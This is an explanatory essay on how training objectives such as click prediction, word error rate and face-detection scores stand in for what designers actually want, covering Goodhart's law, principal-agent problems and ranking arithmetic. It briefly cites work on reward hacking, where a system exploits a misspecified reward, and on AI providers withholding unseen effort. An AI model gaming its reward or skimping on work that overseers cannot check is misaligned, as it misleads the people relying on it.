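# Training objectives and the true objectives they stand in for: why optimising clicks can miss what designers want

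## From what designers want to what a program minimises

In machine learning, engineers choose a numerical score for a program's performance instead of writing out the steps of a task. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program's internal settings, sometimes billions of them, to improve the score. This score is the training objective. Engineers call it a loss when lower is better and a reward when higher is better. What designers want affects what the algorithm learns only if the objective or the data reflects it.

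The arrangement is older than machine learning. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls it the "standard model" of artificial intelligence and summarises it in *If We Succeed* (2022) as "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest." A route planner gets a cost function and a destination and searches for the path that minimises the cost. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, gets a reward function and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. The same arrangement appears in neighbouring fields, where control theorists minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise utility. In each case, the objective comes from outside the machine and stays fixed.

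This is fine when people can write down exactly what they want, as they can for a game of Go. Usually they can't, so they write down a proxy, a measurable quantity that they hope moves with the thing they care about. The true objective is what the designers, or the people they serve, want from the system, whether or not anyone can measure it.

### A news site, link by link

Suppose a news site fills its front page by predicting clicks. Getting from the site's purpose to a working program takes a chain of substitutions:

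1. The site should serve its readers well. This is the true objective.
2. No instrument measures that, so the managers adopt an aim they can count: readers should come back.
3. Whether readers come back takes weeks to find out, and the answer rarely depends on one article. So the engineers record something immediate for every article on the screen, namely whether the reader clicked.
4. The learning algorithm needs one number to minimise. The training objective becomes the error between predicted clicks and recorded clicks.
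5. Predictions do not fill a page by themselves. A ranking rule turns them into a choice of what to show and in which order, and the simplest rule puts the highest prediction at the top.

At step 4, such a program minimises its errors in predicting clicks. It gets a perfect score if it correctly predicts that nobody will click, so it is inaccurate to say that it "optimises clicks" at this step. The push towards clicks begins at step 5.

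Aftenposten, Norway's leading national newspaper, runs a more careful version of this chain. Its stated maxim is to strengthen democracy and freedom of speech through trustworthy journalism. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* that the business side watches engagement because it assumes subscribers who read more are less likely to cancel. None of the seven indicators in their experiment counts cancellations directly. The ranking rule gives each article three scores from 0 to 100, for popularity, recency and past click rate, and averages them with weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. In the experiment, the team cut those weights to 0.40, 0.20 and 0.20 and gave the remaining 0.20 to a personal score from a model of which subscribers had clicked which articles over the past 21 days. An article with scores of 80, 60 and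 40 would get 65 under the old rule. For a reader whose personal score for it is 90, it would get 70 under the new one.

People chose those weights by hand. Editors also place the first four articles themselves, and the recency score includes a news value that journalists assign at publication. So the ranking rule restores part of what the newspaper wants that is missing from click records.

The experiment ran for 34 days with about 58,000 subscribers. Readers with the personalised page made about 339,000 clicks on the 563,000 articles they saw; the others made about 336,000 clicks on 641,000. The click rate therefore rose from roughly 52% to 60%, almost entirely because people scrolled past fewer articles. Holzleitner and colleagues take this to mean that readers found what they wanted sooner, and the extra time readers spent on each article they opened supports this interpretation. But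 the click rate alone would have looked just as good if readers had become bored and left early.

The blog post *Optimizing things*, a practitioner's account which holds that every metric is "a proxy for a proxy for a proxy", explains why engineers might not train on a measure closer to the final goal. A usable metric should track that goal (shareholder value, in the post), but it should also allow separate tests, give results quickly and contain little noise. Prediction error meets the last three requirements very well but tracks the final goal poorly. Retention is closer to the goal, but testing it can take months and may well show nothing.

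More than one party can also set the true objective. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) points out that news organisations have journalistic aims distinct from their readers' aims, and that some hold licences requiring them to support a public interest defined in statute.

### Three gaps, of which one is the subject here

A program can fall short of its designers' hopes in several ways, and people often run them together.

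The first gap is between the error count and the loss, which is a smooth substitute for it. If the task is to tell cats from dogs, engineers care about the share of pictures the program gets wrong, but a learning algorithm cannot minimise that share directly. It improves the program through small adjustments that follow the slope of the loss. A small adjustment almost never changes an answer, so the slope of the error count is zero wherever it is defined. Engineers therefore use a smoother number such as cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave to the right answer. When the picture shows a cat, the loss is 0.51 if the program gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, and 0.11 if it gives 0.9. Both answers count as correct, but the loss has a slope that the algorithm can follow from the first to the second.

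That is also a stand-in, but mathematicians understand it well. For two-way classification, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) restates a theorem covering every convex (bowl-shaped) loss. If the loss has a definite downward slope at the point where the program is undecided, then driving the loss to its minimum also drives the error count to its minimum; otherwise there is no such guarantee. Cross-entropy meets this condition. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, works out the rate for smooth losses. Near the minimum, the bound on excess errors shrinks like the square root of the excess loss, so a hundredfold reduction in the excess loss tightens the bound about tenfold. The theorem assumes that the program could represent any function. With a restricted class of programs, as *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*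 (2024) notes, reaching the lowest available loss does not in general mean reaching the fewest errors.

The second gap is between performance on the training data and performance on new data. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give the example of a vision model that learned to associate insects with foliage, and that may fail when an insect appears against another background. They split a trained model's total shortfall into three parts: estimation error, because the sample differs from the world; approximation error, because the model may be too small to represent the best solution; and optimisation error, because the search stops before it finds the best settings. In practice none of these errors reaches zero, but more data, larger models and longer training shrink them, and engineers can detect much of the problem by testing the model on examples held back from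 training.

Suppose the engineers had unlimited data, unlimited capacity and a perfect search. The first two gaps would close. The news site's program would predict the exact chance that a given reader will click on each article. To use invented figures, this might be 12% for a teaser about a celebrity's secret and 5% for a report the reader would be gladder to have read. The ranking rule would put the teaser first. More data would not change this order, and a test on fresh clicks would find no fault, because the predictions are correct. The remaining gap is the proxy gap, the difference between how the proxy ranks outcomes and how the true objective ranks them.

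Something similar happens on real sites. Holzleitner and colleagues describe an earlier study of Japan's most popular news application, in which low-quality articles often had high click rates from readers who then did not finish them. But when that study's researchers restricted personalised recommendations to high-quality articles, the click rate rose. A proxy can agree with the true objective in many cases and still fail in others.

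Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the proxy gap as a subtraction:

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

Here x is the situation, y is the system's output, r* is the true objective, r̃ is the proxy, and Δ is the gap between r* and r̃. The size of Δ can be a misleading measure of harm. A proxy that scores every output ten points too high has a large Δ but does no harm, because the system still makes the same choices. A proxy with a tiny Δ can change what everybody sees if it swaps the top two articles. Wang and colleagues therefore call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's ordering.

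Maier and colleagues argue that the gap is unavoidable for general-purpose systems. Human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave edge cases open, and experiments find people's choices so inconsistent that even one person may have no coherent objective to copy. This inconsistency could also count against the argument, because a proxy cannot diverge from an objective that does not exist. But the argument requires much less than a complete ranking of all outcomes, since a reader who could never rank a thousand articles can still report that the teaser was a waste of time.

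Goal misgeneralisation is a separate failure in which a model learns a different goal from the one its designers trained it on. It can happen even when the training objective has no flaws.

Russell calls the standard model a mistake, despite its achievements, because of the proxy gap. The model applies a definition of intelligence that suits humans, who have objectives of their own, to machines, whose objectives come from people who may specify them badly. He proposes that machines treat the objective as unknown and human behaviour as evidence about it. He accepts that if nothing could ever resolve the uncertainty, this would be equivalent to maximising a fixed objective, the average over the possible ones. When more evidence can arrive, the two approaches differ, because the uncertain machine has a reason to find out more before it acts.

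### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about proxies comes from central banking. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted as Goodhart, 1984) examines the troubled years that followed. The economist Charles Goodhart presented the paper in July 1975 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, and the bank lists it as the first to refer to "Goodhart's Law".

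A first-person account circulating as *Goodhart's law* (2018) describes how central banks tried to control inflation. They could not set it directly, so they looked for a measure of the money supply that they might manage. Each bank tended to pick the one that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Oil shocks and a property boom and bust explained some of the breakdowns, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart said that a pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea the form most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

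A real correlation can break down when someone acts on it. Steele (1999) illustrates this with wedding rings in *What is Goodhart's Law?*. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would achieve very little, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The correlation held when couples could buy rings freely, and the policy would change that condition. Similarly, clicks may go along with reader satisfaction on a front page that editors put together, but that is weak evidence that they will do so on a front page that a program has filled by searching for clicks.

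"Law" is a strong word for this. The same account calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often it holds by building thousands of small simulated worlds with randomly drawn true and proxy rewards. Harder optimisation of the proxy eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of their experiments, so the drop is common, at least in toy settings, but far from certain. Goodhart has since turned to machine learning himself, in *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which models what happens to a prediction when people can pay to alter the facts it relies on.

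### The hired agent

Economists and lawyers had long studied the same difficulty in people. In a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) engages another (the agent) to act on their behalf, but cannot observe or specify everything that matters. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare this problem to designing rewards for machines. Ideally, a complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write such a contract, because drafters fail to foresee things, decide that further drafting costs too much, or care about matters that no court could verify. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane hits or the peas are rotten. Reward designers face similar obstacles, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards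 are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

The comparison with a human agent is imperfect. A human agent has interests of their own, while designers build a machine to serve the designers' interests, which ought to make things easier. But a human agent also fills in what the contract omits. Someone paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention it, because law, custom and the prospect of a bad reputation give them reason to. A robot whose reward counts only boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase.

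Recent work again considers a self-interested agent, now the company that sells the AI's services. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) proposes treating AI agents, or their providers, as maximising payment minus cost, and paying them by results. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies a provider that bills for the amount of computation and so has little reason to supply effort the customer cannot see.

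The most useful result for a news site comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that when only some parts of a job can be measured, strongly rewarding those parts can draw effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, and may do better to pay a flat salary. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to mislead customers about what needs repairing. It can therefore be right to reward the measurable parts less strongly, or to leave them out of the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this result to machines. They cite research suggesting that a social network that optimises click rates may damage its users' longer-term engagement, which clicks were meant to stand in for.

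## Why speech recognition and face detection hid the gap

Speech recognisers and face detectors learn in the same way as the news site's click predictor. A better score usually means a better recogniser, but a front page that gets more clicks may be worse. Speech recognition and face detection also have a gap between the score and what people want, but certain properties of these tasks keep it small. The gap becomes noticeable when one of those properties is missing.

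### Counting wrong words and matching boxes

The standard score for speech recognition is the word error rate. Someone listens to a recording and writes down what the speaker said. This reference transcript serves as the ground truth, a correct answer that people can establish without the system's help. A program then finds the smallest number of edits that would turn the reference into the machine's transcript. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, give the formula:

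$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S is the number of words the machine replaced with others (substitutions), D is the number it left out (deletions), I is the number it added (insertions), and N is the number of words in the reference transcript. A perfect transcript scores 0. The rate can go above 1 because the machine can add any number of words.

Word error rate counts every error equally. If a doctor says "do not give the patient aspirin", which is six words, a recogniser that drops "not" makes one deletion and scores 1/6, or about 17%. Another recogniser that outputs "so do not give this patient aspirin" adds one word and replaces another, so it scores 2/6, or about 33%. The proxy therefore ranks the first transcript as better, although it reverses the instruction and the second preserves it.

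Speech researchers know about this problem, yet *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the word error rate as the de facto standard. Current error rates depend heavily on the recording. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested Whisper large-v3, a widely used open model from OpenAI. The model got 3.5% of words wrong on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of clearly read English, and 31.8% wrong on real Malaysian speech, in which people often mix Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil in one sentence.

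A face detector has to draw a box around every face in a picture. To score a box, a program divides the area that the box shares with the correct one by the total area the two cover. If the correct box is 100 pixels square and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the score is 0.67.

The detector also gives each box a confidence score. The scoring program goes through the boxes from most to least confident, tracking precision, the share of boxes so far that match a face, and recall, the share of faces found so far. Average precision is roughly the precision averaged as recall rises. Suppose a picture contains two faces, and the detector's first and third boxes match them while the second surrounds a lamp. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first face and 2/3 when it finds the second, so average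 precision is 0.83.

Someone still has to decide how much overlap counts as a match. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) follows the common practice of computing the score at ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and taking the mean. The box that is 20 pixels off passes at four of these thresholds, so if it is the only box in a picture with one face, the detector scores 0.4. That box may be as good as a perfect one for a camera that only needs to know where to focus.

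### Tasks with a right answer

In *How to recognize AI snake oil*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides uses of AI into perception, automated judgement and the prediction of social outcomes. He attributes the rapid progress in perception, which includes speech-to-text and face recognition, to a lack of ambiguity. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so a program with enough data and computing power will learn to tell which. Automated judgement includes spam filtering, essay grading, hate speech detection and content recommendation. He argues that programs will never be perfect at these tasks because "reasonable people can disagree about the correct decision."

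He calls the prediction of social outcomes "fundamentally dubious", since nobody can see the future. Such predictions can also substitute a proxy for the true objective, as described earlier. For example, a tool that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend actually predicts re-arrest, because the data record arrests rather than offences.

Narayanan lists content recommendation under judgement, even though a click is at least as definite as a spoken word, since the log shows whether it happened. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the computer scientist who compared reward design to contracts, makes a distinction that helps explain this in a podcast interview, Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*. Predicting which pixels will appear in an image is an objective problem, because people will agree on the correct answer even though they may disagree about how to measure the error.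 But if the system can act, and its actions change which pixels appear, someone can ask whether it would be good for the pixels to go left or right. The images don't contain the answer, which depends on who built the system and what they want from it. Hadfield-Menell calls this kind of information normative.

Predicting a click is objective in this sense, while deciding that a click is worth pursuing is normative. He points out that a platform may have billions of observations to base its predictions on, but the normative part rests on a single decision, "show people what they will click on".

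Transcription also depends on a normative decision, that the program should write down what people say. But people who dictate letters already agree with that decision, and the reference transcript specifies each word the program should write. Narayanan's ground truth therefore matters most when the true answer is also what people want.

### Five conditions, and what happens without them

When someone dictates a letter or points a camera at a friend, five conditions keep the score close to the goal:

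- **The label is the wanted output.** The writer wants the words, and the reference transcript consists of the words.
- **A person can check it at a glance.** Anyone who hears the recording can spot a wrong word, and anyone who looks at the picture can see a missed face.
- **The score has a ceiling.** Once the transcript matches the reference, the program has nothing more to gain.
- **The output does not change the next input.** The program's spelling of one sentence has little effect on what the speaker says next.
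- **A human decides what to do with the output.** The writer rereads the letter before sending it.

Writing code that must pass tests is a newer task that meets some of these conditions, while ranking posts in a feed by predicted clicks meets hardly any. Each condition can also fail within speech recognition or face detection, so we can see what each one contributes.

#### When the words are only a means

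In the early 2000s, speech researchers generally assumed that a recogniser with fewer word errors would also lead to better language understanding. *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy* (Wang, Acero and Chelba, 2003) tested this on spoken requests for air travel information. The system had to fill in a form with the type of request and "slots" such as the departure city.

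They compared two language models, the part of a recogniser that estimates which words are likely to come next. One was an ordinary model, which predicts each word from the two before it. They trained the other on sentences marked up with their meaning, to get the form right. They ran both in a commercial recogniser, then in a slower one they had adapted to this kind of speech.

| Recogniser | Language model | Word errors | Wrong request type | Slot errors |
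|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Ordinary | 8.2% | 7.9% | 11.6% |
| Commercial | Trained for meaning | 12.0% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| Adapted | Ordinary | 6.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Adapted | Trained for meaning | 7.6% | 3.8% | 8.8% |

In the commercial recogniser, the model trained for meaning made nearly 50% more word errors than the ordinary model, but it filled in the form more accurately. Its mistakes tended to fall on words that did not matter. For example, it turned "a flight that flies from Memphis" into "a flight the flights from Memphis", which still identifies the departure city. The ordinary model turned "Alaska airlines" into "last the airlines", which loses the airline's name.

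With the adapted recogniser, the advantage on slots almost disappeared. Wang, Acero and Chelba suggest that slot errors follow word errors more closely when word errors are rare. This makes sense because two nearly perfect transcripts have little room to differ in meaning. But human transcripts with no recognition errors still led to a slot error rate of 5.1%, so perfect recognition would not have solved the whole task. These systems are obsolete, but the same question arises wherever a transcript feeds another program. In *Why Word Error Rate Is Not A Good Metric*, He, Deng and Acero raise it for speech translation, where a word's role in the sentence can matter more than the number of correct words.

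In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) showed two clinicians 298 things that patients had said, each with a faulty machine transcript. The clinicians judged whether the transcript alone would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition, and how seriously. Word error rates only weakly separated harmless transcripts from dangerous ones. In one of the paper's examples, "there is some extra bleeding" becomes "there isn't some extra bleeding", which counts as one substitution.

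This result probably makes the word error rate look worse than it would in ordinary use. Ellis and colleagues left out all the perfect transcripts, which score zero and do no harm, and deliberately added some with many errors. Several of the team also work for Ufonia, a company that runs automated calls to patients. But a hospital needs to know which of its faulty transcripts are dangerous, and the word error rate was little help in identifying them.

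#### When people have to judge the answer

Researchers have proposed several ways to score transcripts on meaning instead of words. *Who Spoke What When?* (2026) replaces the count of edits with a measure of how similar two sentences are in meaning. If a machine hears "it is lovely" as "it is not", the word error rate is 0.33 and the new error is 0.67. *Beyond WER* (2026) separately measures the share of medical conversations in which the transcript turns something like "no fever" into "fever" or the reverse. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) uses an automated judge to assess whether each transcript keeps the speaker's main intent and key details. The judge is run twice, with the two texts in opposite orders.

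Lu and colleagues grade errors by their consequences. The mildest errors change only the wording. More serious ones change how a listener takes the message but not the intended outcome, and the worst change the outcome, including what people decide or do. They give the example of "depart at fifteen" becoming "depart at fifty", a small slip that matters. A large language model helped grade the training examples, and a much smaller model then learned to reproduce the grades.

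These scores are closer to what people want but harder to check, because anyone can count a missing "not", but deciding how much it matters takes judgement. The two clinicians in the medical study at first agreed on only 79% of their labels, mostly because one saw no impact where the other saw a minimal one. They then settled on a single set of labels. An automated judge based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched that set in 90% of 50 test cases, compared with 94% and 80% for the clinicians' own first answers. That is a good result for a small test, but the labels came from two people who had not fully agreed with each other. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (2026) points out that nobody has systematically studied how the settings of meaning-based scores affect their agreement with human judgement.

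Even a word-for-word transcript requires some decisions. Before counting errors, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues removed "um" and "uh", changed "cuz" to "cause" and wrote numerals out as words. They also had to deal with passages that human transcribers had marked as unintelligible, which occurred in 16% of the snippets from one collection and 11% of those from the other. So Narayanan's claim that such tasks contain no ambiguity is too strong, although a transcript involves much less ambiguity than a judgement about whether an article was worth reading.

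#### When the ceiling is missing or in the wrong place

If a company scored its dictation program by how many minutes people spent using it, a program that made users correct its mistakes might score better than one that got everything right. The score would also have no maximum, so there would always be a reason to keep people using the program longer. Word error rate avoids both problems because a correct transcript gets the best possible score, zero, and adding words to it would make the score worse.

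But a ceiling helps only if the program has to do the whole job to reach it, and that job includes handling silence correctly. When a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, so N is zero and the word error rate is undefined. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that the standard measure compares a transcript with a reference that contains words, so it doesn't cover text invented during silence.

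Whisper often produces text for audio that contains no speech. Zolkepli ran Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone, and it produced words for 61.9% of them. On music, the figure was 97%. Part of Whisper is in effect a language model trained to write fluent text, so it tends to do so even when the audio provides little information.

One easily defined score for this is the share of silent clips on which the model writes something. A program that never writes anything gets the best possible score, zero. One Malaysian version of Whisper, whose makers had added non-speech sounds to its training, moved some way towards that behaviour, producing words on only 16.7% of the room-tone clips. But it also wrote nothing on 58% of clips that contained repeated speech, and it recovered 41.1% of a set of spoken phrases, against 69.8% for Whisper large-v3.

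Zolkepli therefore measured both how often the model wrote words for clips without speech and how often it recovered phrases that were spoken. He trained new versions on silent clips and synthetic-voice recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best version produced words on 2.4% of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words on 47.8% of real recordings without a voice, down from 99.9%.

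#### When the output comes back as training data

A transcript usually has little effect on what someone says next, but it can strongly affect a later speech recogniser if it is used as training data. The training data for Distil-Whisper, Kotoba-Whisper and NVIDIA's Canary model all include transcripts generated by Whisper. Their developers filter out bad transcripts before training.

Zolkepli argues that this also hides the fault. The new model is trained only on cases Whisper got right, and almost none of these are recordings whose correct transcript is empty. Nothing in the data trains it to output an empty transcript for silence, so it can inherit Whisper's behaviour even though the data contains no examples of it.

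Ordinary collections of speech hide the fault in a similar way, because people have already cut them into clips that contain speech. Zolkepli found that 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of uncut YouTube sound, made a model invent or endlessly repeat words. The figure was 0.41% for GigaSpeech, which draws on YouTube and podcasts but cuts its clips to follow the speech. An engineer who tested only on GigaSpeech would conclude that the problem was rare. A feed affects its own data even more directly, because what it shows people determines which clicks it can later learn from.

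#### When nobody compares the text with the sound

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in 2023. The recordings came from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a comparison group. In 187 cases, or 1.4%, Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken. About 38% of the additions were harmful, for example describing violence or a made-up medical condition. Additions were more common for people whose speech contained longer pauses, as it often does with aphasia.

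One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper got two of the six words wrong and added a nine-word sentence about a mixing bowl and softened butter. Those 11 errors give a word error rate of 183%, which anyone scoring this clip alone would notice. But in a test of 100 six-word clips, with the other 99 transcribed perfectly, the overall rate would be 11/600, or 1.8%, which looks excellent.

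People who use a transcript usually have nothing to check it against, and invented sentences read as smoothly as real ones. Fortune (2024) carried an Associated Press report that OpenAI had promoted Whisper as having near "human level robustness and accuracy". According to IT Brew (2024), the same investigation found about 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems using a note-taking tool built on Whisper, although OpenAI advised caution in high-risk settings. Clinicians can correct the notes, but to catch an invented sentence they have to remember the conversation or listen to it again, which the tool is supposed to make unnecessary.

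### What an average leaves out

Both scores are averages, so they also depend on who is in the test. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, matching the recordings by length and by the speaker's age and sex. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. If a transcript is useless when more than half its words are wrong, 23% of the Black speakers' recordings produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

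A single overall error rate can easily hide this difference. If white speakers supplied 90% of the words in a test, those error rates would give an overall rate of 20.6%, only slightly worse than the rate for white speakers alone.

The cause seems to have been pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar. Publicly available language models predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better on average. Even on identical short phrases spoken by both groups, error rates were about twice as high for Black speakers. The researchers conclude that the companies had probably trained on too few recordings of Black speakers. All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so regional accents may explain part of the difference. But error rates also rose with the number of features of African American Vernacular English in a recording, which supports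 the main explanation.

These figures describe products that are many years old. The fault was mostly a shortage of data, which more recordings could reduce without changing the training objective. The proxy gap was in the score, because an overall average gave the companies little reason to look for the shortage.

The evidence for face detection is more mixed. Dooley and colleagues tested three commercial and three academic detectors on more than five million pictures after adding blur, snow and other distortions. Errors were generally more common for people who were older, had darker skin or looked masculine, and for dimly lit faces. But the picture collections lacked suitable boxes marking the correct location of each face, so the researchers used each detector's output on the undistorted picture as the right answer. If a detector missed a face in the clean picture, the test could not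 count that as a mistake. The results therefore show how much distortion changes a detector's output, not how often it finds faces in clean pictures.

Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, come closer to the second question. They added labels for perceived ethnicity and sex to WIDER FACE, a standard test collection, and found that detection performance was notably lower for Black people's faces. Leaving Black people out of the training data also widened the differences between groups more than leaving out any other group. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, collected 10,318 pictures from 81 countries and areas, with the consent of the people in them, and used them to test eight specialised tasks, including face detection. Their findings include lower performance for older people.

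By contrast, *FairDeFace* (2025) reports that one detector, MTCNN, found nearly 100% of faces in every collection tested, which suggests very little bias. The results need not conflict. If a detector finds almost every face in a set of easy pictures, its detection rate can't differ much between groups. The detection rate also doesn't measure how well each box fits the face.

Equal accuracy would not answer Hadfield-Menell's normative question. Narayanan considers face recognition an ethical concern because it is so accurate, and Dooley and colleagues list uses that range from searching photos on a phone to watching a whole population and picking targets in war. A detector that draws the same boxes gets the same average precision in all of these uses.

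## How click prediction decides what people see

The news site described earlier could predict clicks perfectly and still put the wrong article first. Real platforms also predict what users will do and then rank items by those predictions.

### From a log of clicks to a probability

Engineers describe each showing of an item as a list of numbers called features. Some describe the user, such as the topics they have opened before, and others describe the item, such as the words in its headline. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) explains how Google predicted clicks on the advertisements shown with search results. The features came from the search query, the text of the advertisement and other data about it. There can be billions of features, but typically only a few hundred are nonzero for any one showing.

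Google's model was a logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot x}}$$

Here x is the list of features, w is the list of weights, w·x is the total and p is the predicted probability of a click. If the total for some reader and article is −2, p is about 12%.

The program then sees whether the reader clicked, and computes the log loss, which is the two-outcome version of the cross-entropy described earlier:

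$$\ell = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

The label y is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. In the example, the loss is 2.13 if the reader clicks and 0.13 if they don't. The program adjusts each weight in proportion to the error, p − y, times the feature's value. If three features equal 1, the rest equal 0, and the step size is 0.1, a click would raise the prediction for the same reader and article from 12% to 15%, and no click would lower it to 11.5%. Google's system had to make billions of predictions a day and update its weights quickly as new results came in.

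Many newer systems use a neural network in place of the weighted sum. X, formerly Twitter, uses a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, to predict the probability of each kind of engagement. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan says that most large platforms, whatever their method, are in effect working out how similar users engaged with similar posts.

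Average log loss is lowest when the predicted click probability equals the actual click rate. If a fraction q of readers click, the average loss from predicting p every time is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). The slope of this expression is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is zero only when p equals q. For example, if 20% of readers click, predicting 20% gives an average loss of 0.500, while predicting 30% gives 0.526 and predicting 10% gives 0.545.

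A model is calibrated if its predictions match the observed rates, so that readers click on about 20% of the showings to which it gave a 20% chance. *Your First Objective*, a chapter of Google's rules for machine-learning engineers, points out that logistic regression provides some calibration automatically. When the loss is at its minimum, the errors add up to zero across all training examples that share a 1-or-0 feature, such as "the headline contains a question". The average prediction for those examples therefore equals their actual click rate.

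A model can be calibrated overall and still be useless for ranking, as it would be if it gave every article the site's average click rate. A good model also doesn't have to be confident that a particular person will click. A prediction of 1% can be exactly right, since users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok, according to Narayanan.

### From a probability to a choice

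To fill a feed, a platform first narrows the available posts to a few hundred candidates. The model makes a prediction for each one, and a ranking rule orders them, usually with some adjustments for variety. Google's rules describe the basic method as ranking posts "in decreasing expected value". Here "expected value" has its statistical meaning, the average of a label that is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, rather than what the post is worth to anyone.

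Suppose a news site has three articles and knows what each is worth to a reader who opens it, which no real site knows. The units are arbitrary, and zero means the reader is as well off as if they had scrolled past.

| Article | Click probability | Value if opened | Expected value per showing | Minutes if opened | Expected minutes per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax guide | 0.05 | +4 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.15 |
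| Celebrity teaser | 0.20 | −0.5 | −0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Hospital investigation | 0.08 | +3 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.16 |

The click probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Ranking by them puts the teaser first, then the investigation, then the tax guide. But the expected value of showing an article is its click probability times its value if opened, which puts the teaser last. If the site shows the teaser 1,000 times, the teaser gets 200 clicks and leaves readers 100 units worse off. Showing the investigation 1,000 times instead would get 80 clicks and leave readers 240 units better off.

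As with the earlier pair of articles, predicting clicks more accurately would not improve the order of the page, though a prediction error might. For example, the order would be right if the model wrongly gave the teaser a click probability of 0.04.

Ranking articles by click probability would serve readers perfectly if every opened article were worth the same positive amount. It misplaces the teaser because the teaser's value is so different from that of the other two articles, which are close enough in value to be ranked in the right order.

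Now suppose the site ranks by expected watch time (reading time, for an article), which is the click probability times the minutes people spend on the item after opening it. The investigation comes first with 0.16 minutes per showing, followed by the tax guide with 0.15 and the teaser with 0.10. This order matches the readers' interests. People leave the teaser quickly, so the new proxy partly reflects their disappointment.

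Then the site adds a video with a click probability of 0.10. People who open it watch for 12 minutes and end up one unit worse off. Its expected value is −0.10, as bad as the teaser's, but its expected watch time is 1.2 minutes, more than seven times that of anything else on the page. Ranking by watch time puts the video first because it treats every minute as equally valuable, the same mistake that ranking by clicks makes with clicks.

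McMahan and colleagues explain that Google's advertising auction uses advertisers' bids along with the predicted click probability. A bid is evidence of what a click is worth to the advertiser. This site lacks that input because nobody bids on behalf of the reader of a news page.

### Why engineers choose clicks anyway

*Your First Objective* tells engineers to start with an objective that is simple, observable and attributable to something the system did, such as whether someone clicked, downloaded, forwarded or rated an item. The chapter advises against starting with indirect effects, such as whether the user came back the next day. It also tells engineers not to try to have the algorithm work out whether users are happy or better off, questions it calls important but "incredibly hard".

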